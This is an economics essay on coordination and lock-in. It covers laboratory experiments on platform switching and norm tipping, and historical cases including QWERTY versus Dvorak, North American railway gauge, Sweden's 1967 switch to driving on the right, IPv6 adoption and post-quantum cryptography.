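Everyone earns 9 if all four players use A and 7 if all four use B. Suppose all four are on B. A seller who moves to A alone earns 1, a loss of 6. But her move leaves each buyer earning only 2 on B, and a buyer who joined her alone would earn 7, so both buyers have a reason to follow. Once one does, she earns 7 again. Once everyone is on A, she earns 2 more per round than she did when everyone was on B, so three rounds make up for her loss.

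In the other game, a player who switches first and alone loses 7, and each player gains only 1 a round once everyone has switched, so the first to switch needs seven rounds to recover. Groups left the worse platform there too. In all sixty contests the group ended up on one platform, never the worse one. When the better platform arrived second and charged the higher fee, it took four rounds to reach 90% of the choices.

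In the first free round of the Norwegian rerun, about 60 to 65% of those who had started on the worse platform chose the better one, so few players had to switch alone. The worse platform's head start gave them little reason to expect others to stay on it. Nobody had a choice during the five rounds of monopoly, so players learned nothing from those rounds about what the others wanted.

Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck exists mostly in the minds of theorists. In *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, the economist Peter Klein (2009) wrote that he was increasingly convinced such effects have no economic significance. Bozzo (2009), an economics blogger, objected that the experiment does not test Arthur's account of lock-in. A platform's payoffs depend on who is using it in the current round, not on how many people have used it before, so a head start doesn't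 improve it. Every round also has the same two players of each type, so there is no order of arrival that small events could change.

Both objections are right, and they limit the result to coordination among people who can all move now. But the players did solve a coordination problem. Heggedal and Helland found that the game has three stable outcomes that involve no randomising: everyone on A, everyone on B, and one buyer and one seller on each. Bozzo was therefore wrong to think that it had only one equilibrium, which would have made it trivial.

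### A change to one payoff

With the original payoffs, Heggedal and Helland got almost the same result as Hossain and Morgan. By the third contest, the better platform had 93% to 99% of the choices, depending on the session. They then ran three more sessions with one payoff changed in each game. In the table above, the amount a seller earns on the old platform when her rival has left and both buyers have stayed rose from 8 to 19.

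In theory the change should make no difference. A seller in that position would stay, since she would earn 8 by staying and only 1 by following her rival. The position also can't last, because the two buyers left with her earn 2 each, and either could earn 7 by leaving. Yet the better platform's share fell below 30% over the last ten rounds. The groups did not settle on the old platform either. In the third contest, 27% of players changed platform from one round to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. The groups failed to agree on any platform, which Heggedal and Helland distinguish from lock-in on an inferior product.

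Risk may explain some failures to switch to a better platform. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) found that markets tip to the more efficient platform when the platforms differ mainly in quality. According to Heggedal and Helland, the exception came when the better platform was the riskier choice for someone unsure what the others would do, and its share hovered between 50 and 60%. But risk, by the standard measure, doesn't explain why coordination broke down in the game with the payoff of 19, where the better platform is still the safer one. Heggedal and Helland's explanation is that people repeat whatever has paid them well, so a player who has once earned 19 on the old platform keeps going back to try to earn it again.

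The head start also mattered. In the third contest with the altered payoffs, the better platform averaged a 24% share when the worse one had gone first and 51% when the better one had. Under the original payoffs the gap was much smaller, 93% against 99%. Hossain and Morgan's finding therefore holds up for the payoffs they used, but it doesn't generalize to all platforms. An old arrangement that occasionally lets a few people earn a great deal may be much harder to leave.

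### Norms that outlast their support

Hossain and Morgan's players wanted the better platform as soon as it appeared, but a norm often loses support gradually, as people learn more or a new generation grows up. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) simulated this gradual change in a game with 1,020 students in San Diego, divided into 54 societies, most with twenty members. In each round, everyone met a random partner and both chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every society settled on it. But in each round, anyone who still preferred blue had some chance of switching their preference to green, until eventually everyone preferred green. All the players knew how preferences would change.

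When two partners chose different colours, both paid a penalty. Each player's penalty increased with the number of people in the society who had chosen the other colour, so players who switched early paid the most.

Let q be the share of the society choosing green, let b be the benefit of choosing green to someone who prefers it, and let p be the largest penalty. Suppose the penalty rises in proportion to the share choosing the other colour. A person who chooses green meets someone choosing blue with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q), so she expects to pay p(1 − q)². If she chooses blue she expects to pay pq². Her gain from choosing green is

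b − p(1 − q)² + pq² = b − p(1 − 2q),

which is zero when

q = 0.5 − 0.5(b/p).

This is the tipping threshold. It is 50% when change brings no benefit, and it falls as the benefit grows relative to the penalty. Andreoni and colleagues compared thresholds of 43%, 30% and 23%, reaching 30% by raising the benefit and 23% by lowering the penalty. The values in the next table are calculated backwards from those thresholds, on a scale where the largest baseline penalty is 100.

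| | Baseline | Larger benefit | Smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of change, b | 14 | 40 | 14 |
| Largest penalty, p | 100 | 100 | 26 |
| b/p | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Tipping threshold | 43% | 30% | 23% |
| Movers needed out of 20 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss to a lone mover per round, p − b | 86 | 60 | 12 |
| Rounds of benefit that repay one round alone | 6.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The last row explains who will go first. Andreoni and colleagues assume that each person has a belief, γ, about how many rounds sooner the change will come if she moves now. Each of those rounds is worth b to her. She therefore moves once her loss in the current round, p(1 − 2q) − b, is no greater than γb, which gives her a personal threshold of

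0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)(b/p).

If this is zero or less, she will move even if nobody else has. In the baseline, she must believe that one person's move will speed up the change by more than six rounds. Andreoni and colleagues estimate that γ averages about 1.7, with a standard deviation of 1.9. On those figures, only one or two people in a hundred would go first in the baseline, but more than half would with the larger benefit. Their simulations accordingly predict that nearly every society with a threshold below 35% will change, and hardly any above it.

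### What happened in the nine conditions

Andreoni and colleagues ran six societies in each condition.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Ten members instead of twenty | 43% | 3 of 6 |
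| Instant news of what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| A poll in round 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| A reward for leading | 43% | 3 of 6 |

The model's often-quoted 96% success rate covers the first four rows, where it correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of 24 societies, missing only the one that kept blue despite a threshold of 23%. That is impressive, but the experiment doesn't locate the drop very precisely. Apart from the societies that set their own penalties, none had a threshold between 30% and 43%, so the 35% figure comes mainly from the model.

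The threshold is 43% in all of the last five rows, and the formula alone would have predicted no change, yet 16 of the 30 societies changed. Andreoni and colleagues account for the difference by estimating a higher γ wherever expectations improved, with an increase of 345% for the poll and 258% for the public information. This describes the results reasonably well, but predicting whether a poll would work requires knowing beforehand how much it would raise γ, which can't be determined from the payoffs.

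#### Societies that set their own penalties

In the fourth condition, the most troubling, members could choose how heavily to penalise others for a mismatch, so they could have made change easy. On the scale of the earlier table, any penalty below about 47 would have brought the threshold under 35%. An average threshold of 40% corresponds to a penalty of about 70. The penalties also rose over time, while support for blue fell.

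In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, Andreoni and colleagues explain how this came about. People who still preferred blue set high penalties from the start. People who had come to prefer green then began to raise them too, to avoid the losses of a messy transition. According to the working paper, people were especially likely to raise the penalty after they had lost a lot from mismatches themselves. Five of the six societies therefore kept blue, even when nearly everyone would have preferred green.

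Some of this behaviour may be rational. A society that splits evenly between the colours loses an average of 25 per person per round in penalties on the same scale, while a completed change gains each person 14 a round. The gains soon exceed the losses if the transition is quick, but may not if it is slow. The societies of ten had the lowest average earnings of all nine conditions because their transitions were slow. Although half of them changed, they earned less on average than the baseline societies, none of which changed.

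#### Polls, news and rewards

In the poll, members said which colour they preferred, at a point when a clear majority was likely to prefer green. They did not have to act on their answers, so the poll was much like the announcements in Farrell and Saloner's model. In the public information condition, members read in the instructions what most people in other societies had preferred at each stage. Across these two conditions, nine of twelve societies changed (the VoxEU column gives ten).

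David Smerdon, Theo Offerman and Uri Gneezy (2020), in "Everybody's Doing It", found that bad norms persist when people are uncertain what others value, and that stronger social pressures make them more persistent. A poll would address that uncertainty. But in the San Diego game everyone knew from the start how preferences would change, and the baseline societies still stayed with blue, so a bad norm can survive without uncertainty about what others want. The poll may have worked by giving everyone the same moment to act on what they could already have worked out, and perhaps also because few people work out such things until somebody shows them the numbers.

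Letting members see immediately what others were choosing did not help groups switch. One society changed rapidly, but people in the other five made fewer attempts to switch than in the baseline. Would-be leaders learned sooner that almost nobody was following them.

The reward went to the four members who had chosen the eventual winning colour the longest. It produced a group of early movers in every society, but only three societies crossed the threshold. Paying leaders gives no added incentive to the slightly more cautious people who have to switch next. Across all the conditions, most leaders would have earned more if everyone had kept choosing blue, even when the change succeeded. Leaders tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity, and men and women were about equally willing to lead.

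### Minorities that never give way

Andreoni and colleagues had to wait for leaders to appear, but Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) supplied them in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used the same alternative name.

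The ten groups formed five pairs, with a minority below 25% in one group of each pair and a minority of 25% or more in the other. In the groups below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In every group at 25% or above, between 72% and 100% of the other players adopted it. The two groups in one pair differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate switched to the new name.

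The two names were equally good, so the formula from the San Diego game would give a threshold of 50%. A quarter was enough because people judged by their recent experience and the confederates never adapted to anyone. Centola and colleagues could predict 80% of choices by assuming that each person picks whichever name would have done best in roughly the last twelve rounds. If a fifth of the group uses the new name, someone who has met twelve random partners has about a 0.4% chance that most of them used it. If a quarter uses it, the chance is about 1.4%. Each person who switches makes the new name slightly more common for everyone else, and with enough confederates, people switch to it faster than they switch back.

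Centola and colleagues expressly say that their figure of a quarter is not a rule for changing society, although it has become popular as one. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, with only one group at each size. In their model, the critical size depends on how many past rounds people remember, but it stays well below half even when they remember more than a hundred. *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021), a theoretical paper, suggests that much smaller minorities may suffice.

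Nothing in the experiment made the new name better than the old one, either, so a committed quarter of the group could presumably have replaced a good convention with a slightly worse one. The confederates also had no losses to worry about. A real early mover who held out as long would take a loss on every mismatch, and most people in San Diego were unwilling to do that.

### Why the results differ

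Relative to the gain from a full move, the penalty for moving alone is similar in both experiments, so it does not explain why Hossain and Morgan's groups moved and the San Diego baseline societies stayed. A lone mover loses seven times what a full move would gain her per round in Hossain and Morgan's second game, and about six times in the San Diego baseline. But Hossain and Morgan's leader needs only one follower to recover her old payoff, and both players of the other type have an immediate reason to join her. In San Diego, an early mover loses money in every round until nine of the twenty people have moved.

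The societies of ten partly test the explanation, since they needed five movers instead of nine. Three of the six changed, compared with none in the baseline. That fits the explanation, but with so few societies, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven.

The timing of the choice differs too. Hossain and Morgan's players all got the new platform in the same round, after a monopoly that nobody had chosen. The students in San Diego had freely chosen blue for many rounds, and then changed their minds at different times. Each had seen plenty of evidence that others would choose blue and had no reason to expect a change in any particular round. If that is what held them back, it would also explain why a poll had such a large effect.

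In all these experiments, people could change their choice in the next round for free. This makes leading less risky, because a failed attempt means only one bad round, whereas Farrell and Saloner's firms cannot switch back. It also means that followers may not stay with the new choice. In the groups where Centola and colleagues used a small minority, the players who tried the new name eventually went back to the old one. A laboratory group that switches easily is therefore weak evidence that an industry would switch if its members had to scrap equipment first.

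The sessions in San Diego lasted less than 75 minutes, paid an average of about $36, including $10 for turning up, and put nobody's job or marriage at risk. Centola and colleagues point out that people's emotional commitment to established behaviour could add to their resistance. When they gave the people in their model a bias towards the old convention, the minority needed to overturn it was only marginally larger, but that result comes from simulated people. An hour is also too short for anyone to build a business around the old arrangement, or for the new one to improve with use as Arthur's technologies do. A short session can also make a group look too cautious, since a transition whose benefits would outweigh its losses over twenty years may not do so over a few dozen rounds.

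The players in the platform and colour games all end up wanting the same thing, but outside the laboratory some people go on preferring the old arrangement. A 2026 simulation, *The evolution of identity signals for co-ordination in diverse societies*, has two groups who prefer different greetings. When those preferences are weak, everyone converges on one greeting, and a majority can make its own preference the norm, although runs with identical settings sometimes end differently. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) uses a threshold model in which people differ in how much they care about others and about fairness. Depending on the mix of people and on what the new behaviour costs, the same campaign can tip a population into the new behaviour, barely change it, or provoke a backlash.

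## Historical cases: keyboards, railways, roads and the internet

Typists, railways and motorists had years to build skills and businesses around an old arrangement, unlike players in laboratory experiments. The long record of what they did next is open to dispute, and economists have argued most about the keyboard.

### The QWERTY keyboard

Computer keyboards use the QWERTY layout, though nothing in their engineering requires it. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The letters on his machine sat on metal bars that struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight, and tended to jam when used in quick succession. Sholes spent about six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams. In 1873 the gunmaker Remington took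 over manufacture, and its mechanics made the last changes. They moved the R into the top row, which let a salesman type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, using only that row.

QWERTY had no great lead at first. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs had no swinging bars, and some used an "Ideal" keyboard, with ten letters in one row that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those rival machines began to offer QWERTY too, just when better engineering had removed the original reason for it.

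David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. Offices wanted machines that available typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, so each QWERTY purchase and each newly trained QWERTY typist gave others more reason to choose the same layout. Offices bought the machines but had little reason to pay for training that an employee could take elsewhere. As in Arthur's model, a few early choices could decide which layout won, though in David's version each choice only makes the next one more likely to go the same way.

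Manufacturers could also refit their machines with another layout more and more cheaply, while a growing number of typists had a skill that was expensive to replace. Manufacturers therefore adapted their machines to the typists. David concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardise too early on the wrong system, and that decentralised decisions had kept it there.

David's claim that the system was wrong depended on there being a better one. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the layout's extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of their return to full-time work.

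### The typing trials

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found almost no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. *Typing Errors* (1996), their popular version in Reason, describes how they searched library after library for the Navy report before getting a copy from an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts. David later said that he had not read the report before writing his article.

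The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%. A group of 18 who practised on QWERTY gained 28% from a start of 29 words a minute. But in its report the Navy compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half, so the comparable figure would have been roughly 50%. The Dvorak group still gained more, but the Navy did not report how it picked either group, and it dismissed two earlier trials as unfair. Dvorak himself, who owned the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion, and according to a later investigator he ran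 the experiment.

Earle Strong tested the QWERTY and Dvorak layouts in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speed. Strong then gave them further training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. He concluded that the government would never recover the cost of retraining. Two small trials in the 1970s also found that typists needed about 100 hours to return to roughly their old speed.

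Strong's trial shows whether an employer should retrain the typists it has. It is much weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn, since all his Dvorak typists had years of QWERTY habits to overcome. The ergonomic evidence on that question suggests a modest difference. Puffert reports that the studies Liebowitz and Margolis relied on put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%, while the ergonomist Donald Norman puts it at about 10%.

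An advantage of that size may not be worth the trouble of switching. Suppose a typist loses 100 hours of output to retraining and then types 5% faster. She will break even after 2,000 hours of typing, which is about a year of full-time work but eight years at an hour each working day. The same 100 hours of practice on QWERTY would have made her faster too. Liebowitz and Margolis's core argument is that an arrangement may persist because it is good enough once people count what they would lose by leaving it. The Navy's figures, by contrast, imply a yearly return of over 2,000% on retraining, and it is hard to believe that every employer with a typing pool ignored it. The risk of losing a trained typist to another firm would not explain that, since few typists leave within the ten days needed to recoup the investment.

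Anyone can now switch a computer to the Dvorak layout in its settings, so a person who wants to use it no longer has to wait for offices to buy new machines. Few people have switched. The coordination problem that David described has largely gone, but switching still takes effort and brings only a small benefit.

The reasons QWERTY won are less settled. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the popular story, in which a single contest in Cincinnati in 1888 decided the outcome, is false. Newspapers reported many contests, and within months a typist on a rival machine, the Caligraph, was giving demonstrations at over 140 words a minute. Liebowitz and Margolis inferred that QWERTY won because no rival could beat it. Puffert points out that David's argument rested on who taught touch typing, not on the contest. He adds that neither side has established how much of the teaching came from manufacturers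 and how much from independent schools that taught only QWERTY.

More recent work has made the layout look less accidental. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) counted how often a typist copying Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would strike two letters in a row whose typebars were adjacent on an early Remington. This happened 146 times in 145,000 words with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. They conclude that QWERTY was near-optimal for its machine, and that economists should stop using it as their model case of an inferior standard. In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), Kay had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from similar experiments, which he thought strongly supported David. Both readings are possible, because QWERTY could have solved a mechanical problem in 1873 and still have outlasted its purpose, since modern keyboards have no typebars.

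### When persistence is a mistake

The keyboard dispute rests on a disagreement about what would count as a failure. Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees. In the first degree, an early choice persists but does no harm. A country that happened to start driving on the left has lost nothing if both sides of the road are equally good. In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third degree, people know of a better alternative worth more than the full cost of arranging it but do not take it.

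In their view, only this last kind, an avoidable error, counts as a market failure, because to say that a market failed, one has to name something that would have done better. A government official in 1873 who knew no more than Remington did would have chosen no better keyboard. If moving everybody to a new keyboard now would cost more than it gained, a government today should leave them alone.

Liebowitz and Margolis apply the scheme to home video recorders. If the VHS and Betamax formats were equally good, VHS's victory harmed nobody. If Betamax later turned out to be better, buyers were unlucky. The outcome was an avoidable error only if most early buyers already preferred Betamax and bought VHS because they did not know that others felt the same. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that VHS was in fact the better product for most people. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly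 two years, but its first cassettes held only an hour. VHS recorders with a four-hour capacity went on sale in 1977 and outsold Betamax within months, so Sony's head start evidently did not protect it. Puffert notes, however, that makers and shops also backed VHS because they expected it to win.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that the three degrees classify outcomes, whereas path dependence describes a process. He also thought that the test for an avoidable error was almost impossible to meet. If a population would gain from leaving, even after counting all the effort and expense of organising the move, sensible people would already have left. We would therefore expect to find few such cases, however much damage path dependence had done. David and Arthur use "lock-in" to mean a stable state that a population will not leave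 without some outside push, whether or not leaving would be worthwhile.

An example with invented numbers shows why the cost of escape matters. Suppose a better standard would be worth 20 to a population, but moving to it now would cost 30. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that people should stay where they are. But if adopting the better standard at the beginning would have cost only an extra 2, the population is 18 worse off than it could have been. Under the scheme, this doesn't count as a failure if nobody knew enough at the time. David argues that an adviser should still care about this loss, because other standards are at an early stage, when changing them costs little.

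He added that people rarely leave a bad arrangement as it is. They patch it, which keeps the problem from ever looking serious. The cost of the patches then appears in the accounts as useful investment, as it did when companies repaired old software before the year 2000.

I think we should separate the question of whether anyone should switch now from the question of how much harm the old arrangement has already done. The first depends on future costs, and on that question Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about keyboards. But a high cost of switching is not evidence that the old arrangement has done little harm.

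### Railway gauge

Railways offer better evidence about the harm incompatibility causes, because a train cannot run on track of the wrong width. In the mid-1860s the eastern half of North America had nine regions, each with its own prevailing gauge. In *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890* (2000), Puffert calculated that from 1855 to 1865 a train from an average starting point could reach only 17% or 18% of the continent's network without meeting a change of gauge.

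The builders of the early lines expected to carry local traffic, and their engineers mostly used whatever gauge they had used before. Ohio acquired a gauge of 4 feet 10 inches because the promoters of one railway reportedly bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order, having liked its whistle, and laid their track to fit it. Later lines nearly always matched their neighbours. Buyers in Arthur's model follow whichever technology leads overall, but a railway company cares mainly about the lines it connects with. When Puffert simulated such choices, each region settled on one gauge, but the continent as a whole had several. Most engineers today would prefer a gauge somewhat wider than the standard 4 feet 8½ inches, but Puffert considers the loss from using the narrower one small. Having several gauges was much more expensive.

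*The Ties that Bind* (Gross 2017) collects contemporary accounts of the expense of differing track gauges. In the 1850s, each change of gauge delayed a through shipment by a full day while workers moved the load between trains. Railways also had to keep spare wagons idle at every such point. They later tried workarounds. Workers could lift a wagon and swap its wheels, but the mismatched wagon ran slowly and tended to tip over on curves. Wheels that slid along their axles worked loose and caused derailments. A third rail was expensive and fit only if the two gauges differed by at least eight inches.

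By the early 1880s most of the continent had converted to the standard gauge through mergers and agreements between neighbouring lines. The main exception was the American South, where about three-quarters of the track had a gauge of 5 feet. A single railway in the middle of the region would have gained little by converting alone, because it would only have moved the break in gauge to its own borders. After two large lines to the Midwest converted in 1881 and 1885, the remaining railways agreed to change together. They converted 13,000 miles of track on 31 May and 1 June 1886. Traffic stopped on 30 May and was running again by the evening of 1 June. Crews had driven many of the new spikes in advance, so on most stretches they only had to move one rail three inches inwards. The railways chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, half an inch over the standard, because it matched an important connecting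 line and standard trains could run on it.

The railways could agree on a date because they belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which had its own permanent staff and already fixed its members' prices and shares of traffic. Gross used the cartel's records to compare rail and steamship traffic on 52 routes before and after the gauge change in 1886. Steamships carried freight between the same cities but were not subject to breaks in gauge. After the change, freight moved sharply from ships to rail, especially on shorter routes, where a day's delay had mattered more. The effect disappeared at about 700 to 750 miles.

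Total shipments did not rise, however, and the cartel did not lower its prices. Gross estimates that with competition, freight rates would have fallen by about 10% and shipments would have grown by about 9%. The members had solved their coordination problem but kept the gains for themselves. Gross says it is uncertain whether they would have solved it without a cartel, though railways elsewhere on the continent had converted without this cartel.

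Even where everyone agrees that a common gauge would be better, it may be too late for converting to be worthwhile. When Puffert wrote, Spain still used its own wide gauge because converting would have cost an estimated $5 billion.

### Sweden changes sides

Swedes drove on the left until 3 September 1967, although their land neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. Drivers therefore sat near the edge of the road, with a poor view of oncoming traffic when they wanted to overtake on a narrow road. In an advisory referendum in 1955, about 83% of voters still chose to stay on the left. All of them would have to go through the trouble of changing, and many seldom met a foreign driver. Parliament voted to switch anyway in 1963, partly because the number of cars was growing and each year's delay would make the change more expensive.

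Drivers can't safely switch to the other side of the road before everyone else does. A fixed date solved this by having everyone switch at the same moment, so nobody had to guess whether others would follow. Bus companies also knew when they would need vehicles with doors on the right, and road authorities knew when their signs and junctions had to be ready.

The ban on driving on the left mattered mainly for a few hours. The authorities kept nonessential traffic off the roads in the early morning. Any vehicles still out had to stop at 4:50, cross slowly to the right and wait until 5:00 before driving on. That prevented a dangerous period in which some drivers had changed sides and others had not. An authority had to start the change, but the law hardly needed enforcing afterward, because drivers have every reason to keep right when oncoming traffic does the same.

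Public preparation dealt with the separate problem of habit. A driver may know the rule, agree with it and still drift to the left when tired. The government sent a leaflet to every household and ran a campaign that included a pop song. It also temporarily lowered speed limits so that mistakes would do less damage. Because the campaign was so hard to miss, each driver could also be confident that the others had heard the same message.

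Accidents fell after Sweden switched to driving on the right, then returned to their earlier level within about two years. This suggests that drivers were unusually careful at first, and it gives little support to the idea that the right was a much safer side. Sweden's experience shows that a government can move a whole population to a new arrangement overnight. The smooth switch doesn't show whether the government should have overruled the voters. That depends on the value of easier cross-border traffic and better visibility.

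### Two moves on the internet

The internet's basic communication rules have changed by decree once. On 1 January 1983, the managers of ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, required its few hundred computers to switch from an older set of rules to the one the internet still uses. During 1982 they had briefly blocked traffic that used the old rules, to show those who were slow to switch that they were serious.

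Nobody has that power over the internet today. Every device that communicates directly over it needs a numerical address, and IPv4, the version of the rules adopted in 1983, allows only about 4.3 billion. Engineers published a successor, IPv6, in 1995, with far more addresses than anyone could use up. A device that uses only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv6, so the plan was for everyone to run both until IPv4 was no longer needed.

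Running IPv4 and IPv6 together made it safe to adopt IPv6 early, but it also left little reason to hurry. A website that added IPv6 took on extra work and still needed its IPv4 address to reach visitors without IPv6. Suppose a website earns 100 from its visitors and would save 2 by turning IPv4 off. If x is the share of visitors who can reach it over IPv6, turning IPv4 off would lose it 100(1 − x), so it is worth doing only when x is above 98%. Running both versions therefore makes the transition easier to start, but websites still have a reason to keep IPv4 until nearly all their visitors can use IPv6.

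The central stock of unused IPv4 address blocks ran out in 2011, and major websites and network operators permanently turned on IPv4's successor, IPv6, in June 2012. Fewer than 1% of Google's users reached it over IPv6 at the time. By 2026 the share was about half, more than thirty years after engineers published IPv6. In France and India well over two-thirds of users have IPv6, while in many other countries fewer than one in ten do. India's largest mobile operator built its network in the 2010s, when it could not get enough IPv4 addresses, and used IPv6 from the start.

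Workarounds have made staying on IPv4 tolerable. A home router lets a household's devices share one IPv4 address, and many internet providers now make hundreds of households share one. Companies with spare addresses sell them. Since 2024, Amazon's cloud business has charged its customers half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address, or about $44 a year, which is a manageable expense for a large firm. Sharing has hidden drawbacks, since it makes it harder to connect two people's devices directly or to trace abuse to one household. These are the sort of patches David had in mind. Each is cheaper than forcing a move, and together they have helped keep IPv4 going for decades.

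A second internet-wide move is under way in cryptography. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key and the browser checks the bank's identity. Both steps are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and a large enough quantum computer could solve the ones most such systems have relied on. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, that should resist such a computer. The new methods need more data. For example, the replacement for one common type of 64-byte digital signature takes more than 3,000 bytes.

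Browsers and websites can combine an old and a new method of agreeing on secret keys, so that an attacker has to break both. If the other computer does not recognise the new method, they can use the old one alone. A few large companies turned the combined method on by default, and by late 2025 it protected a large share of web traffic without most users noticing. An early adopter benefits as soon as the computer at the other end also supports the new method. The benefit is easy to overlook because it is protection against attackers who record messages today and decrypt them years later.

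Proof of identity is harder, because a bank that adopts a new signature is still exposed as long as its customers' browsers accept the old kind, which a forger can imitate. The bank is fully protected only when browsers refuse old signatures, and that requires a cutoff date. Browser makers can set one for the web, as they did in 2017 when they stopped accepting an older signature method, and governments can set one for their own networks and suppliers. NIST's 2024 draft timetable would phase out the most widely used old methods from 2030 and forbid them after 2035.

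Those dates were based on the assumption that the danger would come from quantum computers. The discovery of a mathematical weakness in the old methods could force organisations to move sooner, even without a quantum computer. It would make the old arrangement less attractive without making the new one easier to adopt, and it would give many organisations a reason to move at the same time.

### Who can set a date

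| Case | Was the new arrangement better? | Who could set a date? | Could old and new run side by side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dvorak keyboard | Slightly, if at all | An employer, for its own typists | Yes, and now on the same computer |
| Southern railways, 1886 | Yes, because it matched the rest of the network | The cartel | Only with slow or dangerous adapters |
| Sweden, 1967 | Probably, mainly for matching its neighbours | Parliament | No |
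| IPv6 | Yes for the internet, but only a little for most websites | Nobody for the whole internet | Yes, at the cost of running both |
| Post-quantum cryptography | Yes, if the old methods can be broken | Governments and browser makers, each for part of it | Yes for secret keys, but old signatures must eventually go |

The two quick moves were the ones in which people could not tolerate a mix of old and new and someone could set a date for the switch. When the old and new systems can coexist, people can start using the new one without waiting for anyone else, as players in the platform experiment could try the better platform for a round. But coexistence also removes the pressure to finish, so anyone planning this kind of move probably has to decide at the start who will turn the old system off.

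Being able to set a date for a change doesn't make the change a good one. Sweden's parliament could have moved traffic to a worse side of the road just as smoothly. A slow change also doesn't prove that people are trapped. Keyboard users have kept their layout because they would gain little by switching, and it is sensible for a website's operator to keep IPv4 as long as many visitors still need it.

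The five cases differ in too many ways to show which of the three conditions matters most. The railways had a cartel, a few dozen decision-makers and strong commercial reasons to convert, and any one of these might have been enough.

### What famous cases leave out

People know about QWERTY because it lasted. Few write the history of arrangements that users abandoned easily, though Liebowitz and Margolis listed many in Reason. For example, personal computers displaced mainframes and Windows displaced DOS, both within a few years. Suppose 1,000 industries were offered something better, and 950 switched while 50 did not. If historians wrote about 20 of the 50 and only 10 of the 950, two-thirds of the published cases would be about lock-in, even though 95% of the industries had switched.

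There is also a bias in the other direction. Historians can study the keyboard case because Dvorak built an alternative and complained when nobody bought it. When an old arrangement is so secure that nobody tries to design a rival, they have no patent, trial or dispute to find. Those cases may be the most harmful.

People also remember a switch that succeeded on a set date more easily than one that never had a date. Writers on coordination often mention Sweden's switch to driving on the right, but less often the US Metric Conversion Act of 1975. The Act made conversion voluntary and set no deadline, and Americans still buy petrol by the gallon.

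People also exaggerated the keyboard story as they repeated it. For years economists cited the Navy trial without having seen it, and a typing contest in Cincinnati, one of many, came to be described as the event that settled the keyboard layout for good. David was more careful than many who used his example. He wrote in 1985 that one story could not establish how much of the world works this way. To find out, a researcher would have to choose a set of arrangements before knowing which of them had lasted.

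## Natural experiments: rights that are lost by leaving

Access rights are easier to study than keyboards, because several natural experiments have changed what some people would lose by leaving. They involve Mexican farmers' claims to their fields, American homeowners' cheap mortgages, and job-based health insurance.

### A reason to stay that neighbours cannot remove

Suppose a farmer would earn 3 more by working in the city than by working his field, and the field is worth 5 to whoever holds it. If he forfeits the field by leaving, he loses 2 by going. That loss is the same however many of his neighbours have left, so there is no tipping threshold. A fixed date for everyone to leave, like the one that let the southern railways convert together, would not help, because every family would still lose 2. If the rule changed so that he could leave and still keep the field or rent it out, he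 would gain 3 by going, and he would go even if nobody else did.

Under the old rule, he would lose 2 by leaving, and the next holder of the field would gain 5. He stays because none of the 5 would go to him.

A right that is lost by leaving changes only some people's decisions. If a farmer's field is worth 5, a farmer who could earn 6 more in the city will give it up and go, and one who would earn less there will stay under any rule. Only farmers who would gain between 0 and 5 by moving stay because of the rule, so none of them misses out on more than 5. Such a right can prevent many moves and still do modest harm if most of those moves were worth little. People who stay can also lose access, as when a bank stops serving customers who don't use its app, but that loss depends on how many others have moved.

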